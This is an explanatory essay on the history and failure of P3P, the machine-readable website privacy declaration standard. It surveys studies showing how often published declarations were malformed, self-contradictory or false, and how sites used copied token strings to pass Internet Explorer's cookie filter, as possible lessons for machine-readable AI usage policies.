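# What failed machine-readable privacy declarations predict for published AI usage policies

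## What was P3P, and how did a browser act on a website's declaration?

An AI usage policy is an organisation's published statement of how it uses artificial intelligence, or of what people may use its AI systems for. Such a policy is usually a page of prose, but organisations are now also being invited to publish theirs as small files that software can read. The web offers some evidence on whether those files would be informative. From 2002, websites could publish their privacy practices in a code that browsers could read, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P). Many of the published codes were wrong, and the one major browser that relied on them eventually stopped doing so.

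A file of this kind is a machine-readable declaration, meaning a statement of policy in a fixed format that software can act on without a person interpreting it. If a bank publishes a file stating that a member of staff reviews every loan application its AI system turns down, that is a conduct declaration. It describes what the bank itself does, so it is either true or false. If a newspaper publishes a file asking AI companies not to train their models on its articles, that is a usage request, which others can honour or ignore but which cannot be false. False declarations and ignored requests are different problems, and a solution to one may not help with the other. P3P dealt with conduct declarations, so its record is most relevant to files like the bank's.

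### From unread policies to a standard

P3P came out of a worry that nobody could be expected to read privacy policies. In *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (2012), the computer scientist Lorrie Faith Cranor cites a 2008 estimate, which she made with Aleecia McDonald, that reading the policy of every site a person visits once a year would take 244 hours a year. The concern already existed in the mid-1990s, when the US Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, began to take an interest in online privacy. Cranor chaired the group that wrote P3P, so she tells its history as an insider, though a fairly disenchanted one.

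The proposed remedy was to have a user agent, a program such as a browser, read the declarations and act for the user. *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006), a revision of the standard, required a user agent to act on behalf of only the user.

Early proponents wanted this software to read websites' declarations and also negotiate with the sites over privacy while people browsed. A browser might, for example, withhold a telephone number or provide it in return for a discount. People would look for sites whose practices suited them, and a market for privacy would form. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, began a formal process in 1997 after nearly two years of informal discussion, and published P3P 1.0 in April 2002.

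P3P's developers dropped negotiation during those five years. Cranor gives three reasons: it made the software more complicated to build, industry showed little interest, and some participants doubted that it would help consumers. In 2000 Cranor and Paul Resnick gave some theoretical support to the last doubt. They analysed P3P negotiation mathematically and concluded that it would probably push websites towards strategies that did nothing for consumer privacy. A rough explanation is that a site that expects to negotiate has a reason to start by asking for more than it needs.

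P3P was a one-way system in which a site declared its practices, the user agent compared them with the user's preferences, and the user or the software accepted or rejected the site's terms. W3C (2002) described P3P in its announcement as a standardised set of multiple-choice questions about a site's privacy practices, with the answers in a form that browsers could process. The specification gives the example of an imaginary shopper, Claudia, who can tell her browser to warn her whenever a site asks for her telephone number, or only if the site would pass the number on or use it for something besides her order. If she chooses the second setting and the shop declares neither practice, she sees no warning and completes her purchase.

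### The full policy and the compact policy

A P3P site published its privacy policy in a full version and a shorter one. The full version was a file on the website written in XML, a text format that wraps each piece of information in a named tag. The site needed no special server software. It put a short index file at a standard address, which browsers used to find the policy for each page. The policy identified the company, gave its contact details, stated whether visitors could see the data it held about them, and usually explained how to complain. It then gave one or more "statements", each describing a batch of data using fixed lists of 17 categories of data, 12 purposes, six kinds of recipient and five approaches to keeping or deleting the data.

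The working group argued at length over these lists. Some members thought consumers only wanted to know whether a site shared their data. Company representatives wanted to distinguish sharing with subsidiaries from sharing with business partners, with firms that had similar privacy practices, and so on. Cranor once counted about three dozen proposed types of recipient. The group settled on six, and when she later built user agents, she found no use in showing people more than three. Critics later called the vocabulary both too complicated and too crude to describe what companies did.

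The standard required sites to state what they did rather than what they did not do. If no term fitted exactly, a site had to choose the nearest one and explain the difference in prose. Sites were also forbidden to make false or misleading statements, but Cranor and colleagues acknowledged that P3P had no technical means of making sites act as they had declared, and left enforcement to the law and to industry's own programmes.

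The compact policy was the short form, and it covered only cookies, the small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often to recognise the visitor later. When a server set a cookie, it could also send a string of three- or four-character codes, called tokens, that summarised what the site did with the data involved. This was meant to save time, because a browser could evaluate a compact policy immediately, whereas a full policy ran to several kilobytes and had to be downloaded separately.

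Compact policies were optional, but a site that used one also had to have a full policy, which remained the authoritative version. The site had to summarize the full policy in good faith and keep both versions in force for at least the lifetime of the cookie. Cranor warned in a 2004 slide presentation that the compact form may oversimplify a site's policy.

The specification contains a worked example, for an imaginary company, that shows what the oversimplifying amounts to. The compact policy is this:

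`NON DSP ADM DEV PSD IVDo OUR IND STP PHY PRE NAV UNI`

| Token | Question it answers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NON | Access | Visitors cannot see the identified data the company holds about them |
| DSP | Disputes | The full policy gives a way to complain |
| ADM | Purpose | Administering the website |
| DEV | Purpose | Developing and improving the site |
| PSD | Purpose | Making decisions about visitors under a pseudonym |
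| IVDo | Purpose | Making decisions about identified individuals, who may opt out (the "o") |
| OUR | Recipient | Only the company and its agents receive the data |
| IND | Retention | The company keeps data indefinitely |
| STP | Retention | The company keeps data only as long as the stated purpose requires |
| PHY | Data | Physical contact information |
| PRE | Data | Likes and dislikes |
| NAV | Data | Pages visited and time spent on them |
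| UNI | Data | Identifiers that single out a visitor |

IND and STP seem to contradict each other because the compact version merges two separate statements from the full policy into one list. In the first statement, the company keeps cookie data about preferences and page visits indefinitely, for administration, development and profiling under a pseudonym. In the second, it uses the visitor's first name, preferences and a unique identifier to make decisions about her as an individual. She can opt out, and the company discards the data when it no longer needs them for that purpose. Software that reads only the compact version cannot tell which retention rule applies to which data, and a cautious program would have to treat names as kept indefinitely.

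Compact policies had the same problem with data sharing. According to Cranor, a site that shared anonymous preferences but never contact details could not say so, and even an accurate compact policy would make it appear to share everything. The 2006 revision addressed this by adding curly brackets to group the tokens that belonged to one statement. Internet Explorer never adopted the brackets, and W3C closed the working group that year because industry had stopped taking part.

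### What Internet Explorer did with a cookie

Microsoft's Internet Explorer mattered more to P3P than any other software. Netscape 7 also supported the standard, but Firefox, Safari and Chrome never did. In March 2001, a year before the standard was final, Microsoft (2001) announced that Internet Explorer 6 would accept, downgrade or deny a cookie based on the context in which a site sent it and the contents of the site's compact policy.

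Context here means whose cookie it is. A first-party cookie comes from the site the user is visiting. A third-party cookie comes from some other site, typically an advertising network with a banner on the page, which can use it to recognise the same person across many websites. Users could adjust the browser's treatment of both with a slider that had six settings, running from blocking all cookies to accepting all of them. The default was "Medium", and it worked like this:

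1. A server sent a cookie, with or without a compact policy.
2. The browser checked whether the cookie was first-party or third-party.
3. If a third-party cookie came with no compact policy, the browser blocked it, a rule that Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation* (2013) still describes as the default more than a decade later.
4. If there was a compact policy, the browser checked its tokens to see whether the cookie was "unsatisfactory". It rejected unsatisfactory third-party cookies. It accepted unsatisfactory first-party cookies but deleted them at the end of the browsing session, so the site could not use them to recognise the visitor next time.
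5. If the compact policy was satisfactory, the browser accepted the cookie as it was.

The browser's decision depended on whether a cookie was "unsatisfactory". Microsoft defined this as a cookie that contained or gave access to personally identifiable information which the site used for unstated purposes, or passed to unstated recipients, without the user's consent. The developer article *Privacy in Internet Explorer* describes it more simply as a cookie that collects such information and gives the user no choice about its use. A single letter could therefore affect the browser's decision. In the example above, IVDo means that a visitor may opt out of decisions about her as an individual, whereas IVD, without the "o", means that she cannot.

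The test examined only what a site declared. The browser had no way to find out what a company did with its data, and by default it accepted invalid tokens, which many sites came to exploit. It also did not compare the compact policy with the full policy. Microsoft's *Internet Explorer Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) Standards Support Document* records that the browser downloaded a full policy only when the user asked to see it, and that no user setting would make it consult one before deciding about a cookie. Under the standard, a user agent was supposed to fetch the full policy if it could not learn enough from the compact one. Internet Explorer instead based its decision on the compact policy, which could mislead even when honestly written, and did not consider the authoritative full policy.

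Website operators noticed this early. In October 2001 Martin Presler-Marshall of IBM, who helped write the standard, answered a query on the P3P mailing list. Presler-Marshall (2001) said that a site needed only full policies to comply with the standard, but Internet Explorer 6 looked only at compact ones, so anyone whose content appeared on other people's pages should look seriously at P3P. Advertising networks had the most to lose from blocked cookies, and Cranor attributes their wide adoption of P3P to Microsoft's decision. About a third of the most popular websites eventually adopted P3P, but it never spread far beyond those and the sites that depended on third-party cookies.

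Most of the people P3P acted for did not know it existed. Internet Explorer's menus never mentioned it. When the browser blocked a cookie, it showed a small icon, a no-entry sign overlapping an eye, in the bottom corner of the window. Clicking the icon opened a list of blocked cookies, and from there a user could open a plain-language report on any site that had a full policy. Cranor asked hundreds of people at her talks and found that, apart from privacy experts, almost nobody had heard of P3P or knew what the icon meant. She called these polls informal and knew of no formal study, but people who attend a privacy researcher's talk are, if anything, more likely than most to know. In practice, few users set their own preferences, and the browser usually enforced Microsoft's default.

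### The dispute over self-regulation

Supporters presented P3P as a tool for user choice. America Online, in a statement that W3C published with the standard, praised technologies that let consumers "make informed choices about their privacy". Jules Polonetsky, chief privacy officer of the advertising company DoubleClick, pointed instead to P3P's effect on businesses. He wrote that businesses that had never thought about how long they kept data now had to do so, and that having to declare that they kept it for ever had prodded many of them into deleting it. If he was right, a declaration could do some good even if nobody read it, because preparing it made a company examine its own practices. Polonetsky offered no figures, and his employer was among the companies that depended most on third-party cookies.

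Critics thought P3P would mainly affect legislators. In an open letter to its developers in September 1999, the privacy campaigner Jason Catlett argued that industry was using the project "as an excuse to delay the progress of genuine enforceable privacy rights". In June 2000 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington advocacy group, and Catlett's company Junkbusters issued a joint assessment titled *Pretty Poor Privacy*.

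The worry made sense given where American policy was heading. In 1997 the chief counsel of the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency said that officials favoured "self-regulation with teeth". Three years later the FTC endorsed a version of the older fair information principles that dropped their limits on what companies could collect and how they could use it. A company that posted a policy and let people opt out of some uses was now considered compliant. P3P was meant to make posted policies usable, which made this weaker arrangement seem more workable.

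P3P's defenders replied that it complemented enforceable rights rather than replacing them, and several clearly meant it. In statements published by W3C, both Hewlett-Packard and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group that had helped develop the standard, called for baseline privacy legislation. Alexander Dix, the data protection commissioner of the German state of Brandenburg, called P3P necessary but not sufficient. He wrote that it could operate within a framework of legislation, contracts or codes of conduct but could not replace one. Germany already had such a framework and the United States did not, so the disagreement was mainly about whether Congress would treat P3P as a reason to keep delaying legislation.

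Events went roughly as the critics had feared. In 2010, FTC staff concluded that industry self-regulation had been too slow and had failed to provide adequate protection. Two years later, Cranor wrote that the United States was in more or less the same place as in 1996, still without a comprehensive data protection law. This does not show that P3P caused the delay. The standard was little known outside specialist circles, and Congress may well have failed to act for unrelated reasons.

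## How many of the published declarations were wrong?

A P3P declaration could be wrong in three ways. The publisher could break the rules of the format, so that software misread the file or could not read it. The publisher could contradict itself, for instance by declaring that it kept no data after a visit and that it kept data indefinitely. Or the declaration could be well formed and consistent but conflict with the site's plain-language privacy policy or with what the company did. A program can find format errors and contradictions in thousands of files, but finding a false statement takes a person, who has to rely on the company's own account of its practices, which may also be wrong. The evidence on format and consistency therefore comes from large samples, while the evidence on truth comes from a few dozen sites.

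Two groups did most of the measuring between 2003 and 2010. One worked with Lorrie Cranor, who had more reason than most people to want P3P to succeed, and the other worked at the University of Alberta. They used different samples and somewhat different tools, but both found errors in roughly 30% or more of the declarations they collected.

### Format errors

Byers, Cranor and Kormann (2003) conducted the first large census, reported in *Automated Analysis of P3P-Enabled Web Sites*. On 17 July 2003 they checked 5,856 websites, taken from lists of popular sites and from indexes of shopping, news, children's and government sites, and found P3P on 588. About a third of the full policies had technical errors, and about 6% had errors serious enough to stop software from evaluating them.

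Three years later, *P3P Deployment on Websites* (Cranor, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) reported a much higher error rate. The study examined 14,720 full policies collected through Privacy Finder, the researchers' own search service, which showed users how well each result matched their privacy preferences. Format errors appeared in 10,706 of the policies (73%), but only 1,306 (9%) had critical errors, meaning ones that prevented software from evaluating the policy. A typical critical error was an index file that pointed to a missing policy, or a policy file too garbled to parse.

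Most of the other errors were trivial. In 9,155 files, the publisher had used the version label of a draft that predated the final P3P standard. In 6,289, the publisher had left out the policy's name, which causes trouble only when a site has several policies. The 73% figure is therefore a poor measure of harm, since software could still read about nine policies in ten. It is also hard to tell whether the policies had got worse since 2003, because Cranor and colleagues suspected that W3C's free checking program had started to catch errors it used to miss.

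The Alberta figures come from *An Exploratory Analysis of the State of Online Privacy* (Reay, 2007), a master's thesis that brings together several surveys. In November 2006, Reay ran the W3C's checker on the 100,000 most visited websites, as ranked by the traffic-measurement company Alexa. He could reach 94,941 of them and collected 3,282 full policies and 3,089 compact ones. The checker found errors in 30.3% of the full policies and 28.7% of the compact ones. The rate for full policies is far below 73%, possibly because Reay did not count an outdated version label as an error, though the two samples also differ.

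In Reay's surveys from February and November 2005, the error rate varied widely by type of publisher. He checked more than 20,000 sites from six lists. In November, 13% of the full policies on American government sites had format errors, compared with 23% among the 500 most visited sites, 33% among the 300 largest online retailers, and 69% among sites with a BBBOnline certification seal. On the 500 most visited sites, 35% of compact policies were wrong, a higher rate than for full policies, even though compact policies should have been easier to get right. Reay could not explain the difference.

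Publishers rarely repaired their errors. Of the 24 large retailers that had an invalid full policy in February 2005, only one had fixed it by November, although the checker would have shown the others what was wrong in a few seconds. Among the 500 most visited sites, 54 had valid policies in both months, and none had changed the text. Those companies may all have kept the same practices for nine months, but Reay doubted it.

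Cranor and colleagues found slightly more upkeep. They checked about 9,000 sites with P3P daily for eight weeks at the end of 2006 and recorded changes to 38 policies, mostly to contact details or wording. Eight sites changed the substance of their policies, in each case improving the privacy they offered. Some companies were evidently maintaining their files, but very few made substantive changes during those two months.

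### Incomplete and contradictory compact policies

*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) is the largest study of compact policies, the version of the declarations that Internet Explorer acted on. It covers compact policies collected from 33,139 websites in August 2010. Most of the addresses came from Privacy Finder's records, and the study added the 100 most visited sites, the sites certified by the privacy-seal company TRUSTe, and 75 advertising networks. It used programs to apply three tests to each policy.

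| Test | What counted as an error | Example | Policies that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid tokens | A code that the standard does not contain | OPT, a slip for OTP ("other purposes") | 3,839 (11.6%) |
| Missing tokens | No token for one or more of the questions that every policy must answer | A policy with no token for the kind of data collected | 6,402 (19.3%) |
| Conflicting tokens | Tokens that cannot be true together, or a token that makes no sense without another | TEL (telemarketing) without PHY, the category that includes telephone numbers | At least 3,977 (12.0%) |
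| Any of the three | | | 11,176 (33.7%) |

Some publishers swapped letters in tokens, some ran several tokens together without spaces, and some used codes from early drafts of the standard. Others sent strings that had never meant anything in P3P. Leon and colleagues did not count it as an error when publishers wrote CURa for CUR, the token for using data to provide the service the visitor asked for. The "a", for "always", is allowed on other purpose tokens but not on this one, and adding it does not change the meaning. If they had counted the 5,295 policies whose only error was CURa, half of the sample would have failed.

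The test for missing tokens matters because a missing token changes what a compact policy declares. The policy must cover access, purpose, recipients, retention and the kind of data, unless the site declares with the token NID that it collects nothing identifiable. Because sites declare only what they do, software treats an absent token as a denial. A site that leaves out the data category has in effect declared that it collects no data.

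The conflict test flagged policies whose claims could not all be true. The most common error, found in 3,977 policies, was using the token IVA, which declares that data about identified individuals will be analysed, while listing no data that could identify anyone. Another 3,899 publishers declared that they contacted people for marketing but listed no contact details among the data they collected. In 366 policies, the publisher used NID alongside tokens that implied identifiable data, most often an email address. Leon and colleagues thought that some web administrators might not have realised that an email address identifies a person.

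One of the conflict rules may have been too strict. It counted a policy as wrong if it combined NOR, which means that nothing is kept after the visit, with another retention token. Because a compact policy merges separate statements, a site that deleted one kind of data and kept another might accurately declare both tokens. Only 345 policies failed this rule, so it has little effect on the total.

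Compact policies could also contradict the full policies they were supposed to summarise. Reay tested for this by writing a set of rules based on privacy law, such as a rule that a site should not keep data indefinitely, and checking both versions of each site's policy against them. Among 415 American sites with valid copies of both, 82, or almost 20%, met a rule in the full policy but broke it in the compact one. These are contradictions because a site that discloses a practice in the summary should also disclose it in the original. Reay treated the opposite pattern, which he found on 128 sites, as inconclusive, since a site might handle form data, which only the full policy covers, less carefully than cookie data. Some of the 82 conflicts could also have arisen when statements were merged. But all these sites' files had already passed the format check, so the conflicts are in addition to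 the errors counted there.

Leon and colleagues found the required full policy on only 7,016 of their 33,139 sites, or 21%, so most compact policies in their sample had no full policy to summarize or contradict. In Reay's November 2005 survey, 22 of the 68 compact policies among the 500 most visited sites had no full policy behind them. In 2010, that was true of 41 of the 48 compact policies among the top 100. The lists differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the problem had grown. Full policies were present on 26.9% of sites with error-free compact policies, compared with 9.9% of sites whose compact policies had errors.

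### Conflicts with the plain-language policy

To check whether declarations were accurate, Cranor and colleagues took 75 of the most popular commercial websites, 21 of which had both a P3P policy and a plain-language one. Students read each plain-language policy, which took 20 to 40 minutes, and answered multiple-choice questions about it. Software turned the answers into an equivalent P3P policy. The researchers then ran the real and reconstructed policies through the same 67 automatic checks and counted the differences. A second reader verified a random sample of the students' work.

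All 21 sites had conflicts between their prose and P3P policies, with 217 in total and between four and 17 per site. Only two sites correctly listed the kinds of data they collected, and about 80% of the errors on that question were omissions from the P3P version. For example, ten sites disclosed in prose that they collected messages people posted but did not declare it in P3P.

Not every conflict meant that the P3P declaration was false. P3P distinguishes several kinds of customisation and profiling, depending on whether the site builds a profile, whether the profile includes a name, and whether the site uses it to make decisions or only for analysis. These distinctions are confusing, and they accounted for more than 70% of the conflicts over what sites used data for. In other cases the plain-language policy may have been wrong. Four sites said in their plain-language policies that delivery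 companies used customers' addresses only to deliver parcels, but declared in P3P that the companies might use them for other purposes. Cranor and colleagues pointed out that UPS reserved the right in its own privacy policy to use such data to promote its services.

The errors about data sharing are harder to excuse, and people who read privacy policies generally want to know about sharing. In 28 of the 41 errors the researchers found, the site disclosed a recipient in prose but left it out of P3P. Nine of the 28 concerned public forums, where people posting messages can see that others will read them. But 11 of the 21 sites told readers that they shared data with third parties and did not declare this in P3P, although some of them shared only the data of people who had opted in.

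These omissions also affect research that takes the declarations at face value. Cranor and colleagues found that 10% of popular sites using P3P shared data with unrelated companies, compared with 38% of popular sites without it. The first figure came from the sites' P3P policies and the second from plain-language policies. Since publishers tended to understate sharing in P3P, some or all of the difference may come from the declarations rather than from better practices at the sites that adopted P3P.

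The worst case among the 21 was Wachovia, then a large American bank. Customers could open accounts on its website, which requires a name, an address and a Social Security number. Yet the bank declared in its P3P policy that it collected no contact information or government-issued identifiers. It also declared that it did not contact customers for marketing, profile them or share their data with anyone. In its plain-language policy, it told customers that it marketed to them, analysed their behaviour online and might share their data with affiliated companies.

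As a result, Wachovia's P3P policy passed Privacy Finder's low, medium and high privacy settings. Cranor and colleagues concluded that an accurate policy would not have fully satisfied the medium or high setting. A customer who had set the software to strict privacy would have seen Wachovia receive the best possible rating.

Wachovia seems not to have known that its P3P file existed. In its plain-language policy, the bank explained P3P and said it did not currently publish a P3P policy. When the researchers wrote to ask, customer service staff said the bank had never had one. The P3P file also linked to a different plain-language policy from the one linked at the foot of every page on the site. Wachovia had corrected the problem by February 2007, but before that a customer's software would have acted on the file's false statements. Someone had probably set up the file and nobody was responsible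 for it afterwards; nothing suggests that the bank meant to deceive.

The sample was small, at twenty-one popular sites. But Cranor and colleagues also found that popular sites were less likely than others to have critical format errors, so there is no particular reason to think that obscure sites would have been more accurate.

Leon and colleagues made a similar check by hand on compact policies, at 41 sites. They found the following:

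- 15 sites had no plain-language privacy policy to compare with.
- Five had one that did not mention cookies.
- Two had compact policies made up entirely of meaningless tokens.
- Four had slight discrepancies between the compact policy and the plain-language one.
- 15 had major discrepancies.

The compact policy conflicted with the plain-language one at all 19 sites where a comparison was possible. This does not show that every compact policy on the web was false, because the researchers did not choose the 41 sites in their sample to be typical. Eleven were among the most visited sites whose compact policies had already failed the automatic tests. The other 30 all used a single string that a blogger had recommended and that thousands of sites had copied.

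The copied string contained no invalid, missing or conflicting tokens, so it passed all three automatic tests. The 4,360 policies in the full sample that consisted of this string were therefore not among the 11,176 counted as having errors. Leon and colleagues call their total a lower bound because their programs could detect policies that broke the rules or contradicted themselves, but not well-formed policies that were untrue.

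The video site Hulu misspelled OTPa as OPTa in its declaration, and the programs caught the error. Hulu also used NID, which declares that a site collects nothing identifiable. The researchers discovered that this was wrong only when they read Hulu's plain-language policy, which told visitors that the company might link their cookies to personally identifiable information.

Even the comparisons by hand checked declarations only against other declarations, not against what companies did with their data. If a company misdescribed its practices in the same way in both versions of its policy, none of these studies would have detected the error.

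### How much the errors mattered

Cranor and colleagues judged that P3P was still generally useful for telling a good privacy policy from a bad one. They rated each of the 21 sites at Privacy Finder's low, medium and high settings, first from the P3P policy and then from the plain-language one. Most of the errors left the rating unchanged. By their figures, the two versions gave the same result in 45 of the 63 comparisons.

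In 13 of the 18 comparisons that differed, the site looked better in P3P than in prose, and in the other five it looked worse. At the medium setting, which warned users if a site shared identifiable information with others, seven of the 21 sites triggered no warning even though their plain-language policies would have.

Some publishers instead declared too much. Yahoo declared in its P3P policy that it might collect information about visitors' health and politics and might share data with affiliates for unspecified purposes, but it disclosed neither practice in its plain-language policy. Cranor and colleagues had two theories. Yahoo may have wanted a policy broad enough that it would not need updating with every new service. It also automatically attached its policy to websites it hosted for other businesses, so it may have had to allow for practices it knew nothing about. In their searches,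 the researchers found Yahoo's policy on 4,015 host names.

They considered overstatement fairly harmless because it shows users the worst case. That is true for someone deciding whether to trust Yahoo, but less true for someone comparing sites. Yahoo's policy triggered a warning at all three settings, and a small shop that Yahoo hosted would have triggered the same warnings however careful it was. Declarations written to cover every possibility are safe for the publisher, but they do not help readers tell publishers apart.

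P3P also led companies to publish some information they had not published elsewhere. The standard required sites to state how long they kept data, which American law mostly did not. Twelve of the 21 sites disclosed something about retention in P3P and nothing in their plain-language policies. This is the best evidence in these studies that a fixed format can make publishers answer questions they would otherwise skip. But eleven sites used retention codes that are allowed only if the plain-language policy includes a timetable for destroying data, and none of the plain-language policies had one.

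The errors in compact policies were also concentrated in a few places, which counts in P3P's favour. Six internet domains accounted for nearly 40% of the faulty policies that Leon and colleagues found, and one of them, the free hosting service Tripod, accounted for 2,575. If each domain counts once, the share with errors falls from 34% to 24%. The researchers estimated that the rate would drop below 15% if companies with many sites corrected their policies. Visitors to Tripod's sites still received faulty declarations, but fewer organisations got P3P wrong than the 34% figure suggests.

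Advertising networks did better than most. Leon and colleagues checked 75 of them and found that 11 sent a compact policy with the cookie that recorded a user's choice to opt out of targeted advertising. Only one of these policies had an error. Six of the 11 networks also had a full policy, well above the average of 21%. The sample is small, and a declaration can pass the automatic tests and still be false. But these companies depended on third-party cookies, and they seem to have taken more care than most with the form of their declarations.

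The errors made almost no difference to how Internet Explorer treated compact policies. Leon and colleagues worked out how the browser would have judged each policy at its default setting, and found that it would have rated only 263 of the 11,176 faulty ones unsatisfactory. The other 97.6% would have passed. Error-free policies passed even more often, at 99.5%, so the 97.6% is not the proportion of faulty policies that got round the filter. Because the filter let nearly everything through, passing it was no sign that a policy was sound, and failing it was too rare to push anyone into fixing mistakes.

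### Was P3P spreading?

The two groups also disagreed about whether P3P adoption was growing. Reay, Beatty and colleagues described adoption as stagnant in *A Survey and Analysis of the P3P Protocol's Agents, Adoption, Maintenance* (2007), the published version of the 2005 surveys. Cranor and colleagues reported the same year that adoption was increasing, although slowly in most sectors.

Cranor and colleagues had three pieces of evidence that P3P adoption was growing. When they revisited the sites from the 2003 census in February 2006, the share with P3P had risen from 10.3% to 13.6%. Among the 30,000 sites that users of America Online's search engine clicked on most, the share rose from 8.5% to 9.8% between December 2005 and December 2006. Over eight weeks at the end of 2006, they also counted 470 new policies and 70 lost ones in Privacy Finder's records. They extrapolated growth of 27%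 a year from that count, though eight weeks is a short period for an annual estimate.

The rise in P3P adoption since 2003 came largely from the E-Government Act of 2002, which required American federal agencies to post machine-readable privacy policies. P3P was the only standard available for doing so. Adoption on the census's list of government sites rose from 2% to 32%, which accounts for nearly 100 of the roughly 150 additional sites with P3P. Adoption also rose among news sites and children's sites, but fell slightly among online shops and in the random samples of commercial sites.

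Reay found the same surge in government and looked separately at other sites. He drew 200 sites at random from each of his lists, repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. Between February and November 2005, in samples of about 1,000 sites outside government, the average number with a valid full policy fell from 94 to 92, while the number with an invalid one rose from 37 to 43. P3P files were therefore becoming slightly more common outside government, but the increase was in files with format errors. Cranor and colleagues had counted every policy they found, including the faulty ones, which explains part of the disagreement. Many format errors were trivial, so the new files may still have been useful.

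The choice of sites probably explains more of it. Among the 100,000 most visited sites, the share with a full policy was about 3.5% in both November 2005 and November 2006. It was around 15% among the first 1,000 sites and fell quickly to about 3% further down the list. Cranor and colleagues sampled the sites that American searchers visited most, where P3P was already most common, so adoption could have grown there without growing elsewhere.

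Both groups' figures suggest that a legal requirement did more for adoption than anything else. Government sites also had one of the lowest rates of format errors in full policies. But the Act was far from fully effective. In November 2005, about three years after Congress passed the Act, Reay found full policies on 107 of the 359 government sites he could reach. Some of the other 252 belonged to state governments, which the federal law did not bind.

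## Why did websites publish empty or false declarations?

Outside government, most publishers had a practical reason to send a compact policy, because Internet Explorer blocked third-party cookies that came without one. Cranor wrote in 2012 that a few companies had adopted P3P to present themselves as privacy leaders, but that most adopters wanted to stop the browser from blocking their cookies. Any string of codes that the browser accepted would do this, whether or not it was true.

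### What the browser checked

Leon and colleagues found that Internet Explorer searched each compact policy for token combinations it treated as unsatisfactory, and accepted the cookie if it found none. It did not check whether the tokens existed, whether the policy answered all the required questions, or whether the answers contradicted each other.

Part of this behaviour came from the standard. In 2001 the P3P working group added a rule that an unrecognised token does not change a policy's meaning. Joseph Reagle (2001) of W3C thought this sound, because otherwise nobody could have confidence in a P3P statement. The rule stopped publishers from inventing a code that changed the meaning of the standard ones. But the standard also required every compact policy to answer a set of questions, so a string made up only of unknown tokens was not a valid policy. Internet Explorer applied the rule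 about unknown tokens but did not enforce the requirement for complete answers.

When a site sent only invented tokens, the browser discarded them all, leaving an empty policy. P3P software treats a missing token as a denial, so an empty policy amounted to a promise to do nothing with the data. Eric Lawrence, an outside expert on Internet Explorer, wrote in *Strict P3P Validation*, a 2013 post on a Microsoft blog, that a browser following the standard would take such a string to mean that the site did not use the cookie for tracking or anything else. Cranor told Carson, in *Experts say P3P lacks transparency*, an article for an association of privacy professionals, "if you don't say anything, then you don't say something unsatisfactory".

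At the default setting, a site that wanted to set a third-party cookie faced these outcomes:

| What the site sent with the cookie | What the browser did |
|---|---|
| No compact policy | Blocked the cookie |
| An accurate policy declaring that the site used identified data for other purposes and gave visitors no choice | Blocked the cookie |
| An accurate policy declaring the same use, with an opt-out | Accepted the cookie |
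| A policy with the unfavourable tokens left out | Accepted the cookie |
| A made-up word | Accepted the cookie |

An honest site could pass Internet Explorer 6's check if it gave visitors a choice. Clifford Lyon of the technology site CNET explained the rule on a P3P mailing list. If a policy included ONL, the token for email addresses and other online contact details, the browser required an opt-in or opt-out marker on certain other tokens. These included IVA, for analysing identified individuals, and SAM, for sharing data with companies that had similar privacy practices. With those markers, a site could declare almost anything. Leon and colleagues found 2,738 sites using the same string, which listed 15 of the 17 data categories, including health information and government identifiers. The string passed, apparently because it put a marker on every use of identified data.

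A company that analysed identified customers without giving them a choice could start offering one, lose the cookie, or send a policy that omitted the analysis. The last option was the cheapest, and the browser could not detect the omission.

About 99% of the policies Leon and colleagues collected would have passed the filter, which fits this account. A policy that got a cookie blocked was no more use to its publisher than no policy. Publishers who saw theirs fail in testing therefore had a reason to change or remove it, so most of the policies left on the web were ones that passed. Many publishers may also have had nothing unfavourable to declare.

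Some of the companies affected were not tracking people across the web at all. eWeek reported in October 2001 that if a company ran its main site on one domain and its personalised features on another, Internet Explorer 6 treated the second domain as a third party and blocked the company's own cookies. Other companies had more to hide. BetaNews, in *IE6 Privacy Features Cause Advertising Headache*, cited documents showing that America Online, which praised informed choice in public, was reluctant to write a P3P policy because it would have to clarify points it had left ambiguous.

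### Copied strings

The most widely copied faulty policy came from Microsoft. Web pages at the time often displayed other pages in frames. If the framed page came from a different domain, Internet Explorer treated it as a third party and blocked its cookies, so the site could no longer recognize the visitor. Microsoft's *Session variables are lost if you use FRAMESET in Internet Explorer 6*, a support article for programmers, described how a program would look up a value it had stored about the visitor and get back a blank.

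Microsoft's remedy was to send a compact policy. A copy of the advice on the Chinese programming site cnblogs (2006) said developers could "declare that no malicious actions are performed" with the user's data. P3P has no token for that. The string Microsoft suggested was `CAO PSA OUR`, which means that visitors can see their contact details and some other information held about them, the company analyses data under a pseudonym, and only the company and its agents receive the data. The string doesn't state what data the site collects or how long it keeps them, so it was invalid under the standard. For most of the sites that copied it, nobody knows whether the statements it did make were true.

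Leon and colleagues found this string on 2,756 sites, only 31 of which had a full policy. It accounted for nearly a quarter of the faulty policies in their sample. Other programmers passed the advice on, and one wrote on Pete's Bloggerama that "the fix is very simple" (*ASP.NET*, 2007). Another complained in *P3P sucks* (2007) that the browser gave developers no useful information about why it had blocked a cookie. With so little information, developers valued a string that worked, and few had a reason to ask what it meant. Microsoft removed its page shortly after Leon and colleagues published their findings in September 2010, but copies stayed online.

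An even more popular string came from a blog run by the technical publisher O'Reilly. In June 2002 a blogger there, frustrated with Internet Explorer 6, recommended a policy that would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting":

`NOI ADM DEV PSAi COM NAV OUR OTRo STP IND DEM`

A site that sent this string declared that it kept no information identified with its visitors, that it used technical, browsing and demographic data to run and improve the site, and that it shared data with certain other companies unless visitors opted out. Leon and colleagues found the string on 4,360 sites, 12 of which had a full policy. Together the two strings made up more than a fifth of the compact policies the researchers collected.

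The researchers checked 30 sites with the O'Reilly string by hand, including those of Harvard's economics department, a member of the US House of Representatives and the software project Joomla. These three seem unlikely to have set out to deceive browsers. None of the plain-language policies the researchers found at the 30 sites properly matched the string. Many of the mismatches were omissions, where the policy left out a practice that the string declared, but others were clearer conflicts. One site's policy listed cookies for shopping carts, personalised service and targeted advertising, none of which the string covers.

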